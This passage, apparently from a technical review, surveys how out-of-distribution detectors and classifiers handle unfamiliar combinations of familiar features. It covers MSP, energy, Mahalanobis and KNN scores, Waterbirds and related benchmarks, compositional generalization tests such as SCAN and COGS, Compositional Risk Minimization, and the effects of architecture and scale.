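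Separating valid from invalid combinations takes information from outside the images. Efe and Temizel use a written description of the product. Jing and colleagues use GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text, to discard pairs that seem implausible. When their model, COMO, must choose among all combinations, the filter removes these pairs from the possible answers, so COMO can't identify one that does appear in a photograph.

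## Testing whether standard detectors notice

Part-based detectors check arrangements by design, but they need a list of parts. Most OOD detectors are more general. They compute a score from an ordinary classifier's output or internal features, without explicitly checking combinations. Whether they flag an unfamiliar combination depends on what the classifier has learned and what the score measures.

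### What each score responds to

A classifier turns an input x into a list of features e(x), usually the numbers in its second-to-last layer, and then into one raw score f_c(x) for each class c, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the top class:

MSP(x) = max over c of exp f_c(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x).

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) suggests an out-of-distribution input. Suppose a network adds up evidence from the bird and the background, with weights that total 4. For a waterbird on water, both favour "waterbird", so the two logits differ by 4 and MSP is 0.98. For a waterbird on land, the two conflict.

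| Weight on bird | Weight on background | Prediction for waterbird on land | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | Waterbird | 0.98 |
| 3 | 1 | Waterbird | 0.88 |
| 2 | 2 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 1 | 3 | Landbird | 0.88 |
| 0 | 4 | Landbird | 0.98 |

MSP drops only if the network gives weight to both features. If bird and background always match in training, all five networks fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine whether MSP will drop. The first and last networks also have the same MSP, although one is right and the other is wrong. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) reports that a model's wrong answers can be more confident than its right ones on groups where the model is less accurate.

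The energy score uses the logits without converting them to probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp f_c(x).

A high energy suggests an OOD input. An image with strong evidence for one class and none for the other, with logits 4 and 0, has an energy of −4.02. If the evidence is equally strong for both, with logits 4 and 4, MSP falls to 0.5, which suggests a less familiar image, but the energy falls to −4.69, which suggests a more familiar one. A new pairing raises the energy only if the conflicting evidence lowers the logits, for example to 2 and 2, which gives an energy of −2.69.

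The Mahalanobis distance compares features with the average features μ_c of each class:

M(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ.

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the features within classes, so differences count more in directions where the training data vary little. Suppose the network stores bird and background as two separate numbers near +1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If every training waterbird is on water and every landbird on land, a waterbird on land has a score of about 100, compared with about 2 for a typical familiar image. If 5% of each type is on the other background in training, the score drops to about 16. The distance is very sensitive to unfamiliar pairs, provided the features represent bird and background separately. It can still miss unfamiliar combinations of three features, as in the even-parity data, where all eight triples are equally far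 from the average and the features are uncorrelated.

KNN scores an input by its distance to the k-th closest training example. It also works on these features and can detect the missing triples, again only if the features preserve all three values. The value of k acts as the minimum number of similar training examples an input needs to get a low score. If the 56 waterbirds on land in the original Waterbirds training set lie close together, a new waterbird on land gets a low score at k = 50 and a higher score at k = 100.

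A generative model estimates the probability of the input itself, and its score is −log p(x). This score includes the dependence term from the first section, so in principle an unfamiliar pair always raises it. But the rest of the score is much larger. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 values, so at three bits per value, its score is over 9,000 bits. A pair with a combination ratio of 0.001 adds only about 10 bits, which ordinary differences in texture can easily hide.

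### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that minor changes to these scores can't fix them. MSP and energy reflect how unsure the classifier is about which known label to choose, and feature distances reflect how unusual its internal features are. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. An ordinary training image can be hard to label. An image of something new can produce familiar features, because training only rewards the classifier for learning features that help separate its own classes.

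One demonstration used a network trained on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It reached 95% accuracy on those classes, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

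These tests used dogs as a new class, but the same thing can happen with new pairs of familiar features. Training a network to sort clothes by garment type does little to make it represent colour, so its features may not reveal a new pairing of garment and colour.

To find out how well any feature-based detector could do, Li and colleagues built an "oracle". Using features from four networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, they trained a linear classifier to separate familiar images from OOD images, which a real detector never has for training. Even so, the oracle could not fully separate the harder OOD sets from familiar images, and Li and colleagues treat the remaining error as irreducible. They also limited the Mahalanobis detector to the feature directions that worked best on a given OOD set, which raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the directions chosen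 for one OOD set made detection worse on others, so choosing them requires knowing what kind of OOD images to expect.

The oracle would have to be nonlinear to be a fair comparison for unfamiliar combinations, because a linear classifier is not an upper limit there. If both mismatched pairs are missing from the Waterbirds training data, the familiar images occupy two opposite corners of a square and the unfamiliar ones occupy the other two. No straight line separates them, so a linear oracle would have an AUROC of about 0.5 even with perfect features, while KNN could separate them easily.

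In Li and colleagues' tests, performance improved slowly as models got larger. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of new classes described below, a ResNet-50 (a standard mid-sized network) accepted 77% of OOD images at the MSP threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. The largest model they tested, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, accepted 56%. Its oracle error was still over 5%, and the best real detector did much worse than the oracle. Less encouragingly, some models improved sharply because their pretraining data included the supposedly new classes.

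Ensembles raise a different issue. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks, and the detector measures how much they disagree. Bayesian methods do something similar with a probability distribution over a network's weights Θ. The total uncertainty about the label Y, measured by the entropy H, then has two parts:

H(average prediction) = average H(each prediction) + I(Y; Θ).

The last term, the mutual information between the label and the weights, measures the disagreement. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, still recommends model uncertainty as the "premier method" for OOD detection. Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as training data accumulate, even though OOD inputs can still occur. When they trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made OOD detection worse.

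This objection is weaker for unfamiliar combinations. If bird and background always match in training, even unlimited data can't show whether the label depends on the bird or the background, so the distribution over weights need not narrow to a single rule. The members of an ensemble could then disagree about every waterbird on land, but only if they have learned different rules. If they all rely on the background, they will all give the same wrong answer.

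Generative models can get better at detecting OOD data when they fit the familiar data less well. Li and colleagues give an example in which familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD data follow one centred on 2. A model with the correct centre, 0, has an AUROC of about 0.86. Moving its centre far to the left makes it describe the familiar data badly but raises the AUROC to about 0.92, because the model then assigns lower likelihoods to points further to the right. They found a similar conflict on ImageNet features, where making a density model fit the familiar data less well steadily improved detection. A diffusion model, the kind behind many image generators, failed badly at detecting pictures of textures.

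They argue that a detector should estimate the probability that x is OOD, which depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x). Nobody knows the numerator for new classes, but for unfamiliar combinations a natural choice is to assume that OOD inputs combine the familiar values at random. The numerator is then the product of the marginal probabilities, and the ratio is 1/r, the inverse of the combination ratio. So once the features are chosen, detecting unfamiliar combinations is a better specified problem than OOD detection in general.

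Theory does not guarantee that a general detector will succeed. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that, under mild conditions, any single score has the same distribution on the training data as on data from some different distribution. Their proof only changes the probabilities of inputs that already occur, so it doesn't show that missing combinations are among the undetectable shifts. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that detection can be impossible to learn even if familiar and OOD inputs never overlap, but becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates them. Different combinations in a table of attributes are always some distance apart, but their representations in a network's features may not be.

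### Familiar backgrounds without a familiar object

*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) provides the best-known evidence on detectors and linked features. Ming and colleagues describe an image as a combination of features that determine its label, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and environmental features, such as the background. A "spurious OOD" input has a familiar environment but no object from a known class, such as a photograph of a lake without birds. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which 50%, 70% or 90% of each bird type appeared on its matching background. They then used the energy score to detect empty landscapes and, for comparison, photographs of house numbers.

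| Birds on matching background | AUROC, empty landscapes | AUROC, house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.885 | 0.957 |
| 70% | 0.810 | 0.956 |
| 90% | 0.798 | 0.933 |

Empty landscapes were harder to detect at every level, and the stronger link made them harder still. Results varied across the four training runs behind each figure, with standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.08 on landscapes, so the difference between 70% and 90% means little. On average, the networks classified 94% of empty water scenes as waterbirds and 81% of empty land scenes as landbirds, which may explain why detection failed. At 70%, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.995 on conventional OOD images but only 0.827 on landscapes, about the same as energy.

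Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) followed this up with SPROD, described in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It averages each class's features to get one prototype per class, then uses the prototypes to classify the training images. Misclassified images get separate prototypes, on the assumption that they share a background or similar feature with the class they were mistaken for. SPROD then reassigns each image to the nearest prototype within its class, recomputes the averages, and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest prototype. The table gives AUROC on five sets of spurious OOD images.

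| Detector | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals MetaCoCo | Spurious ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.623 | 0.460 | 0.385 | 0.797 | 0.831 | 0.619 |
| Energy | 0.620 | 0.454 | 0.384 | 0.799 | 0.806 | 0.613 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.902 | 0.578 | 0.918 | 0.629 | 0.584 | 0.722 |
| KNN | 0.986 | 0.545 | 0.911 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.803 |
| SPROD | 0.988 | 0.616 | 0.974 | 0.821 | 0.853 | 0.850 |

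On UrbanCars, MSP scores well below 0.5, so the classifier is usually more confident about scenes without a car than about scenes with one. KNN does almost as well as SPROD on Waterbirds. The refinement helps more on UrbanCars and on CelebA, where the classifier predicts hair colour and the OOD images show bald men. Zohrabi and colleagues found that fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds generally made detection worse, especially for feature-based detectors, possibly because it discards information that isn't needed to tell the two bird labels apart.

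All of this is indirect evidence about new pairings, because a detector that does poorly on empty landscapes could still do well on new pairings. An empty landscape has no known object, while a waterbird on land combines a known object with a known background. If the network relies entirely on the background, it will label both with high confidence. If it uses both features, it may still label the landscape confidently because no object conflicts with the background, but it will be less confident about the waterbird because the bird and the land suggest different labels.

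A detector that does well on empty landscapes may also be worse at flagging new pairings. When SPROD finds rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, it gives them their own prototype, which makes later examples look *more* familiar. That is sensible if the aim is to accept every real bird. Kaur, Ji and colleagues argue for this aim in *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (2023), because flagging known classes in new settings would restrict a classifier that can handle them. Their detector for photographs separates the object from the background and scores only the object. It caught 99% of empty landscapes, compared with 23–42% for five standard detectors, but it can't detect an unfamiliar pairing of bird and background.

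### New appearances and several labels

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) found in *ImageNet-OOD* that detectors often react more to how an image looks than to what it shows. They collected and hand-checked 31,807 images of 637 new classes, taken from the same source as the ImageNet training data so that new and familiar images would look alike. They also tested familiar classes with a changed appearance, such as paintings and cartoons. The table gives the AUROC for detecting new classes, averaged over 13 networks.

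| Detector | Familiar images are ordinary photographs | Familiar images are artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.798 | 0.480 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.389 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.648 | 0.378 |
| KNN | 0.593 | 0.369 |

Every value in the second column is below 0.5, so the detectors usually rated a painting of a known class as stranger than a photograph of a new one. None of the nine detectors in the study beat MSP by as much as one point on ordinary photographs. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich barely changed the classifier's confidence. But the image's score from ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, fell from higher than 99% of the new-class images to higher than only 62%. Yang and colleagues also tested networks with random weights, for which no image is familiar, and the detectors still flagged blurred images as OOD and accepted noisy ones.

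More recent figures show a similar pattern. In *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026), ViM had an AUROC of 0.993 and MSP 0.940 on nature photographs from iNaturalist. On SSB-hard, a set of new classes close to familiar ones, ViM scored 0.765 and MSP 0.769. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that most detectors improve as the change in meaning grows, although some also flag large changes in appearance.

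This suggests that detectors may miss unfamiliar combinations, because their parts look normal. It also means that a careless test could give a good result for the wrong reason. If the only photographs of waterbirds on land come from a different camera, a detector may flag them because of the camera rather than the combination.

*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret et al., 2023) compares detectors on five kinds of shift: new classes, adversarial attacks, generated images, corrupted images and images with several labels. Its benchmark, BROAD, includes 2,000 photographs each showing at least two known classes, such as a dog next to a cat. The table compares detection of these photographs with detection of new classes for two networks, a vision transformer (ViT) and a ResNet-50.

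| Detector | New classes, ViT | New classes, ResNet-50 | Several labels, ViT | Several labels, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.906 | 0.673 | 0.719 | 0.675 |
| Energy | 0.955 | 0.738 | 0.713 | 0.616 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.974 | 0.723 | 0.634 | 0.389 |

Mahalanobis was the best of the three on new classes with the ViT, but the worst on photographs with several labels with both networks. MSP did better than energy on photographs with several labels, as one would expect if two classes have high logits. Detection was close to random on similar photographs with only one known class, so the second object, not the source of the photographs, raised the scores.

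This is closer to an unfamiliar combination than an empty landscape, because every object is known. But the benchmark doesn't account for which pairs of objects appeared together in training. Li and colleagues found that familiar ImageNet images with several valid labels also produce uncertain predictions, and that uncertainty scores separated these images from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Much of what MSP detects in BROAD may therefore be competition between two labels, whether or not the pair is new. A waterbird on land has only one correct label, so it would cause such competition only in a network that uses the background to predict the label.

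### A direct test

To test a detector on unfamiliar combinations, one can remove a single cell from a table of attributes, retrain the classifier, and check whether the detector flags images from the missing cell. The single values must stay equally common, or the detector might react to a value that has become rare. In a two-by-two table, this constraint means that removing one cell also empties another. If waterbirds and land backgrounds each make up half of the training data and no waterbird is on land, then no landbird can be on water either.

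Larger tables avoid this problem. With five objects, five backgrounds and 10,000 training images, every object and every background can appear 2,000 times even if one cell is missing. The best control is to train three networks and test them all on the same new photographs of object 1 on background 1.

| Network | Training images | Object 1 on background 1 is |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 400 in each of the 25 cells | Familiar |
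| Missing pair | None in the tested cell, 500 in each of the 8 others with its object or background, 375 in each of the remaining 16 | An unfamiliar combination |
| Missing background | 500 in each of the 20 cells without background 1 | A new value |

For each network, the AUROC measures how well the detector separates these photographs from new images of the 20 cells that all three networks have seen. Because the test images are identical, lighting, image quality and the difficulty of the object can't explain a difference between the networks. Suppose the AUROC is 0.60 for the complete network, 0.62 for the network missing the pair and 0.90 for the network missing the background. The detector then works for new values but barely responds to the new pairing, although 0.62 would look like weak success without the complete network for comparison.

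Other choices can also mislead:

- **Pretraining.** A network pretrained on a large photo collection has probably seen the missing pair already. Training from scratch gives the cleanest result. A test with a pretrained network is still useful if that is what will be deployed, but the "missing" pair is missing only from the later training data.
- **Source of the images.** *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) recommends taking familiar and OOD images from one dataset, to limit differences in appearance.
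- **Number of runs.** One cell and one network aren't enough, since some pairs are easier to detect than others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) studied 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, to measure how much the training method affects detection.

If the detector fails on the missing pair, a nonlinear oracle can help explain why. The oracle is a classifier trained to separate features of the missing pair from features of seen pairs, then tested on new images. If it succeeds, the features contain the information needed to detect the missing pair, and a different score might use it. If it fails, the network has probably discarded one of the attributes, and changing the score won't help. A count based on recorded attributes would flag every image of the missing pair, so it shows what a detector could achieve if it read the attributes perfectly.

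Recording accuracy on the missing pair also helps, since an alarm is less useful if the classifier handles the pair well. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) offers a way to report this. It sets one confidence threshold for the whole Waterbirds dataset, then gives the share of images answered and the error rate for each pairing of bird and background. Both figures are necessary because a low error rate can mean that the model declined to answer most images in a group. The paper gives error rates with 95% confidence intervals, and only for groups in which the model answered at least 25 images.

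Few published studies seem to have run the whole test, with a missing pair, balanced single values, retraining and a new-value control. *The Margin Knows the Background* compares the right groups, but it uses frozen vision-language models instead of retraining them without a pair. The dependency anomalies in ADBench keep single values equally common, but they break every relationship in a table at once. Saranrittichai and colleagues removed pairings of digit and colour from training, but they measured detection of new digit shapes. Researchers have also tried detectors on an agent in the video game CoinRun, which a later section covers. In related work, *Can the Parts Fool the Test?* (2026) concerns counterfactual pairings, and *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) uses information about which objects appear together.

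A partial version of the test would take little extra work, because studies of unseen attribute–object pairs, such as those on UT-Zappos, already withhold pairs from training. Running MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and KNN on the same images would give an AUROC for each detector. The individual attribute and object values would probably not be balanced, so a good result would still need to be confirmed with the three-network comparison.

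## Predicting which unfamiliar combinations a model will handle

Models often handle new combinations correctly, so an alarm about one is worth acting on only if the model is likely to get that input wrong. A network that has learned to recognise suede boots and leather sandals may well label a suede sandal correctly without having trained on one. Researchers in compositional generalization study when models succeed on such inputs. If they could predict success from the training data, a check could ignore alarms for inputs the model is likely to get right.

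### Early tests and divergence scores

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic, so anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". They said nothing in a neural network's design would prevent it from learning one sentence and not the other, unless it implemented a system of symbols and rules.

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned this challenge into a test with SCAN, a dataset in which a network translates commands such as "look opposite left twice" into a series of actions. One version of the training data contains "jump" only as a command by itself, while verbs like "walk" also appear in longer commands. The network must then translate longer commands with "jump", and the early networks almost always failed.

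In COGS, a later dataset, models translate English sentences into logical formulas. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) describes two kinds of test in it. In a lexical test, a single word takes a new role. For example, "hedgehog" is always the subject of a sentence in training and becomes the object in testing. In a structural test, a whole type of phrase takes a new role. Phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training and then appear as subjects in testing. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, scored almost 100% on many of the lexical tests but 0% on this structural test.

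Daniel Keysers and colleagues proposed in 2020 to measure how compositional a split between training and test data is. They call the basic elements atoms and the combinations compounds. If pₖ is the share of element k in the training data and qₖ its share in the test data, the two divergences are

- D_A = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.5 qₖ^0.5, summed over atoms, and
- D_C = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 qₖ^0.9, summed over compounds.

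Each divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they share nothing. A good test of compositional generalization has a low atom divergence and a high compound divergence. In the earlier example where A and B are always equal in training and independent in testing, D_A is 0 and D_C is 0.46. A test set with only mismatched pairs would have a D_C of 1. Because the exponent on pₖ is small, D_C depends much more on whether a compound occurs in training than on how often it occurs. If mismatched pairs made up 1% of the training data, D_C would fall from 0.46 to 0.13.

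Keysers and colleagues tested three kinds of network on turning questions about films into database queries. With a random split of the dataset, all three got more than 95% right. With a split that kept atom divergence low and made compound divergence as high as possible, they averaged less than 20%. Accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose, so that divergence looked like a good predictor of failure.

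### The effect of variety in the training data

Moisio and colleagues found a case where its prediction is wrong. They kept the structural test from COGS, in which phrases like "the cake on the plate" become subjects, and added other kinds of noun phrase to the training data. No training sentence had the tested kind of phrase as its subject. Each row of the table also includes the additions from the rows above it.

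| Training data | Accuracy on the structural test |
|---|---|
| Simple noun phrases, and "on the plate" phrases as objects | 1.7% |
| + phrases like "a dog eating a bone" as subjects | 6.2% |
| + the same phrases as objects | 16.8% |
| + adjectives | 26.0% |
| + relative clauses ("a mouse that walked") | 55.4% |
| + plurals | 69.3% |
| + more verb tenses | 73.3% |
| + two invented kinds of noun phrase | 92.4% |

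Accuracy probably rises because a network that sees many kinds of noun phrase in both roles learns to treat noun phrases as interchangeable. The amount of data doesn't explain the rise, since the first row already includes 60% more sentences than the original dataset, all built from the old patterns. Without those extra sentences, accuracy was 2.1%. The extra verb tenses, which add no new kinds of noun phrase, made little difference. Results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of up to 18 points, but the overall rise is much larger.

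The same pattern appeared in 120 variants of SCAN. A transformer got about 3% or less of the new "jump" commands right when its training included few other verbs, and up to 93% when 90 invented verbs were added. Variety in training helped about as much with new kinds of phrase as with new words, so structural tests may have looked harder only because the older datasets contained hundreds of nouns but very few kinds of noun phrase.

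The invented verbs also raised both divergences, because the test set never used them. Accuracy and compound divergence therefore rose together, with a correlation of 0.94 in the tests on "jump". Training data can differ from test data by lacking something the test needs or by containing a lot that the test doesn't use. Compound divergence can't distinguish these cases, so a high value is only weak evidence that the model will fail.

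Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued in 2019 that some tests of this kind are unfair. By their standard, a training set is fair if a simple learner that memorizes every step it has seen in building up a meaning could work out all the test answers. The structural tests in COGS don't meet this standard. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand sentences whose structure they have never met. People do generalize in this way, but they must be assuming something about how phrases combine, because the examples alone don't determine the answer.

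### When seen combinations determine unseen ones

The simplest such assumption is that each feature contributes separately to the outcome and the contributions add up. Three cells of a two-by-two table then determine the fourth. Dong and Ma proved results of this kind for additive functions in 2022. Lachapelle and colleagues extended them to models that build an image by adding one contribution per factor and that learn the factors without labels. Wiedemer and colleagues allowed other ways of combining the parts, but their result requires the learner to know the combining rule in advance.

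Mahajan and colleagues consider these assumptions too restrictive for photographs. A bird hides part of its background, so the pixels aren't a sum of a bird and a background. They assume instead that the log-probability of an image is additive:

p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − E_m(x, z_m)) / Z(z).

Each energy Eᵢ is low if image x fits the value zᵢ, and Z(z) makes the probabilities sum to 1. An image is probable for "waterbird, land" if one energy is low for "waterbird" and another is low for "land". Each energy can be as complicated a function of the image as necessary.

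To find out which missing combinations the data determine, they write each combination as a list of 0s and 1s, with a 1 for every value present. Call this list σ(z). A combination z′ lies in the **discrete affine hull** of the seen combinations if there are weights α such that

σ(z′) = Σ α_z σ(z) and Σ α_z = 1,

where the sums run over the seen combinations. The weights can be negative. Waterbirds on land are in the hull of the other three groups:

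| Group | Weight | Waterbird | Landbird | Water | Land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | +1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Landbird on water | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Waterbird on water | +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Sum: waterbird on land** | **1** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

The same weights apply to the log-probabilities:

log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + log p(x | waterbird, water) + constant.

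The landbird and water energies cancel, which leaves the energies for waterbird and land. The constant doesn't depend on the image.

If landbirds on water are missing too, only the two matching groups remain. With weights a for waterbirds on water and b for landbirds on land, their weighted sum is (a, b, a, b). A waterbird on land would need a to be 1 in the first column and 0 in the third, which is impossible, so this combination lies outside the hull.

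For two attributes, linking any two seen combinations that share a value makes the hull of a larger table easy to see. The hull contains every pairing of values that appear in the same linked cluster. Suppose the training data show ducks and gulls on both lakes and the sea, and finches and wrens in both forests and meadows. These eight combinations form two separate clusters, so the other eight possible combinations are outside the hull. Adding pictures of ducks in forests joins the clusters and brings the remaining seven combinations inside.

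The main theorem is that if the true and learned probabilities both have the additive form and agree on every seen combination, they also agree on every combination in the hull. It may take only a few seen combinations for the hull to include every possible one. For m attributes with d values each, 2cd(m + 1 + ln d) random draws are enough with a probability of at least 1 − 1/c. With five attributes of ten values each, about 1,660 draws from the 100,000 possible combinations give at least a 90% chance. But real data aren't drawn this way. Ducks tend to appear with lakes, for example, so real combinations are more likely to form separate clusters.

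The result is also sharp, meaning that the guarantee can't extend beyond the hull. In the example with two clusters, suppose we add any function a(x) to the energies for duck and gull and subtract it from the energies for lake and sea. The changes cancel for every seen group, so the model fits the training data exactly as well. But for a duck in a forest, a(x) doesn't cancel, and the prediction can be badly wrong. A model may still be right about such a group, but its fit to the training data isn't evidence that it is.

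Being in the hull doesn't mean that the additive assumption is true. In the data where three features always contain an even number of ones, all four missing triples are in the hull of the seen ones. For example,

(1, 1, 1) = ½(0, 1, 1) + ½(1, 0, 1) + ½(1, 1, 0) − ½(0, 0, 0).

If the possible labels are "even" and "odd", every training example is labeled "even". An additive rule fitted to these examples predicts "even" for all four missing triples, but the correct label for each is "odd".

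### Compositional Risk Minimization

Learning the full probability of an image is difficult, mostly because of Z(z). Compositional Risk Minimization (CRM) avoids this by training a classifier in two steps. In the first, a network computes one energy for each bird type and one for each background, and learns to predict both attributes together. The score for a pair is

−E₁(x, bird) − E₂(x, background) + log(frequency of the pair in training) − offset for the pair.

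The training data provide no offset for a missing pair, so the second step recalculates the offsets for all pairs, including the missing one, by averaging over the training images. It also replaces the training frequencies with equal ones. To get the probability of a waterbird, CRM adds the probabilities of a waterbird on each background. This gives the correct test probabilities for every combination in the hull if the additive assumption holds, the first step learned the training probabilities perfectly, and the assumed frequencies are right.

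The earlier figures for CRM came from removing the waterbirds on land. Mahajan and colleagues also removed each of the other groups in turn, and did the same with four other datasets. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over these removals. "Best alternative" is the best of GroupDRO and two older methods that correct a classifier's scores for uneven group frequencies.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Best alternative | CRM | CRM, no group removed |
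|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 43.0% | 77.3% | 78.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA (hair colour, sex) | 39.0% | 67.8% | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors) | 60.5% | 68.2% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs, negation) | 7.5% | 55.0% | 58.7% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic language, group mentioned) | 55.9% | 65.7% | 67.9% | 70.0% |

CRM is far better than ordinary training on every dataset except NICO++. On Waterbirds, its lead over the best alternative is about as large as the uncertainty, so simply correcting for frequencies gives much of the same improvement. Its lead is clearer on CelebA, and grows to 29 points when the images have five labelled attributes instead of two. Using the offsets from the first step instead of the recalculated ones lowers CRM's accuracy on Waterbirds from 78.7% to 55.7%. NICO++ contains 60 kinds of object in six settings,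 and 23 of the 360 pairings had no training images. CRM reached 40% on this dataset and ordinary training reached 35%, a difference too small to be sure of.

Every group removed in the table was in the hull of the others, yet CRM lost 7 points on Waterbirds and 16 on MultiNLI. Either the additive assumption is only roughly true or the network learned the energies imperfectly, and the experiments don't show which. All the networks were also pretrained, and the missing combinations may have appeared in their pretraining data. CRM needs a label for every attribute, which many datasets don't have.

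### Architecture

Camposampiero and colleagues looked at whether some kinds of network handle new combinations better than others. In their hardest test that uses only attribute values seen in training, a test image may share only one attribute with the closest training image. A network that treats shape and size as one inseparable feature can't pass this test, but it can pass an easier one in which it has already seen the same shape at the same size.

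Among ordinary networks, a modern convolutional network called ConvNeXt was one of the best and plain multilayer networks were the worst. Training for up to 240 times as many steps didn't help. Using a separate network for each attribute raised accuracy by an average of 21 points over ConvNeXt but multiplies the model's size. Camposampiero and colleagues therefore designed *attribute-invariant networks*, which give each attribute its own first and output layers and share the layers in between. The table compares these designs, all based on the same small network, ResNet-18. An answer counts as correct only if every attribute is right.

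| Design | Extra parameters | MPI3D | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 42% | 11% | 34% | 25% |
| Attribute-invariant | 6–16% | 54% | 66% | 44% | 54% |
| Fully separate | 300–600% | 71% | 76% | 47% | 54% |

Across all six datasets, the attribute-invariant design scored 23 points higher than the ordinary one. Its advantage is that errors in predicting colour never change the first layer used for shape. That layer can still learn colour if colour helps predict shape in the training data, and even the fully separate networks made many errors.

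The held-out combinations in these tests form a corner of the table of attribute values, so they are all in the hull of the training combinations. An additive rule could in principle have got all of them right, but the ordinary network got only between 11% and 42% right. The hull shows which answers the training data would determine for a learner restricted to additive rules, and an ordinary network isn't restricted to them.

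### Scale and diversity

More data might teach a network to separate the features without a special design. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* by training ResNet-50 networks on images with two labelled attributes, such as colour and shape. They controlled how many values each attribute had and how many values of the other attribute each value appeared with.

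Each attribute had three values, and each value appeared with two of the other attribute's values in training, so the networks were trained on six of the nine possible pairs. They were almost perfect on those six, but accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78 points on the other three. Accuracy usually fell much less for one attribute than for the other. With four times as many training images, the drops were still 60 to 80 points.

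That last experiment is weaker evidence against scale than it seems. Each value had only one partner, so the unseen pairs were outside the hull, and no amount of data from the same pairs could have determined the answer. The experiment does not show how much additional data would help when the seen pairs are linked.

Accuracy on new pairs rose greatly as training covered more of the possible pairs. It was no better than chance when training included less than about 10% of them, reached 60–80% when training included between 25% and 75%, and exceeded 90% on most of the datasets when training included more than 75%. These results are somewhat inflated because Uselis and colleagues used the test set to choose the best version of each network.

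They also examined the networks' internal features. As training covered more pairs, an image's features came closer to the sum of one vector for its colour and another for its shape. They prove that if the features are exactly such sums, and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two partners per value are enough to classify every new pair correctly. The pairs must also connect all the values, though. In the example with ducks, gulls, finches and wrens, each value has two partners, but no pair connects the two clusters.

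So additive features would let a network learn from few combinations, but the networks acquired such features only after seeing most of the combinations, when few new ones were left to predict.

Pretraining helps to some extent. Uselis and colleagues tested frozen features from CLIP and from DINOv2, a network that learned from images without labels. For some attributes, seeing each value with two partners was enough for over 90% accuracy on new pairs. CLIP did better on colour and DINOv2 on shape, but no model was reliable for every attribute. All the pretrained models beat a network trained from scratch. Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained networks generally did worse than networks trained from scratch, but they fine-tuned smaller networks pretrained on ImageNet, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the fact that a model is pretrained is a poor reason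 to ignore an alarm. Even in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, most pairings of a noun with an adjective never occur, including plausible ones such as "melted apple".

It is often hard to tell whether a combination is new to a language model. Moisio and colleagues describe work in which pretrained models easily handled the structural test in COGS, because subjects of that kind had already appeared in the ordinary text they were trained on. They also note that the largest language models increasingly handle tasks and languages absent from their training data. Redhardt, Akram and Schug argued in *Scaling Can Lead to Compositional Generalization* (2025) that increasing model size and data produces the ability to handle new combinations, as long as the training data cover the space of tasks well enough. This is compatible with the results on images, where more data did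 not help because coverage was poor.

### New sequences of familiar operations

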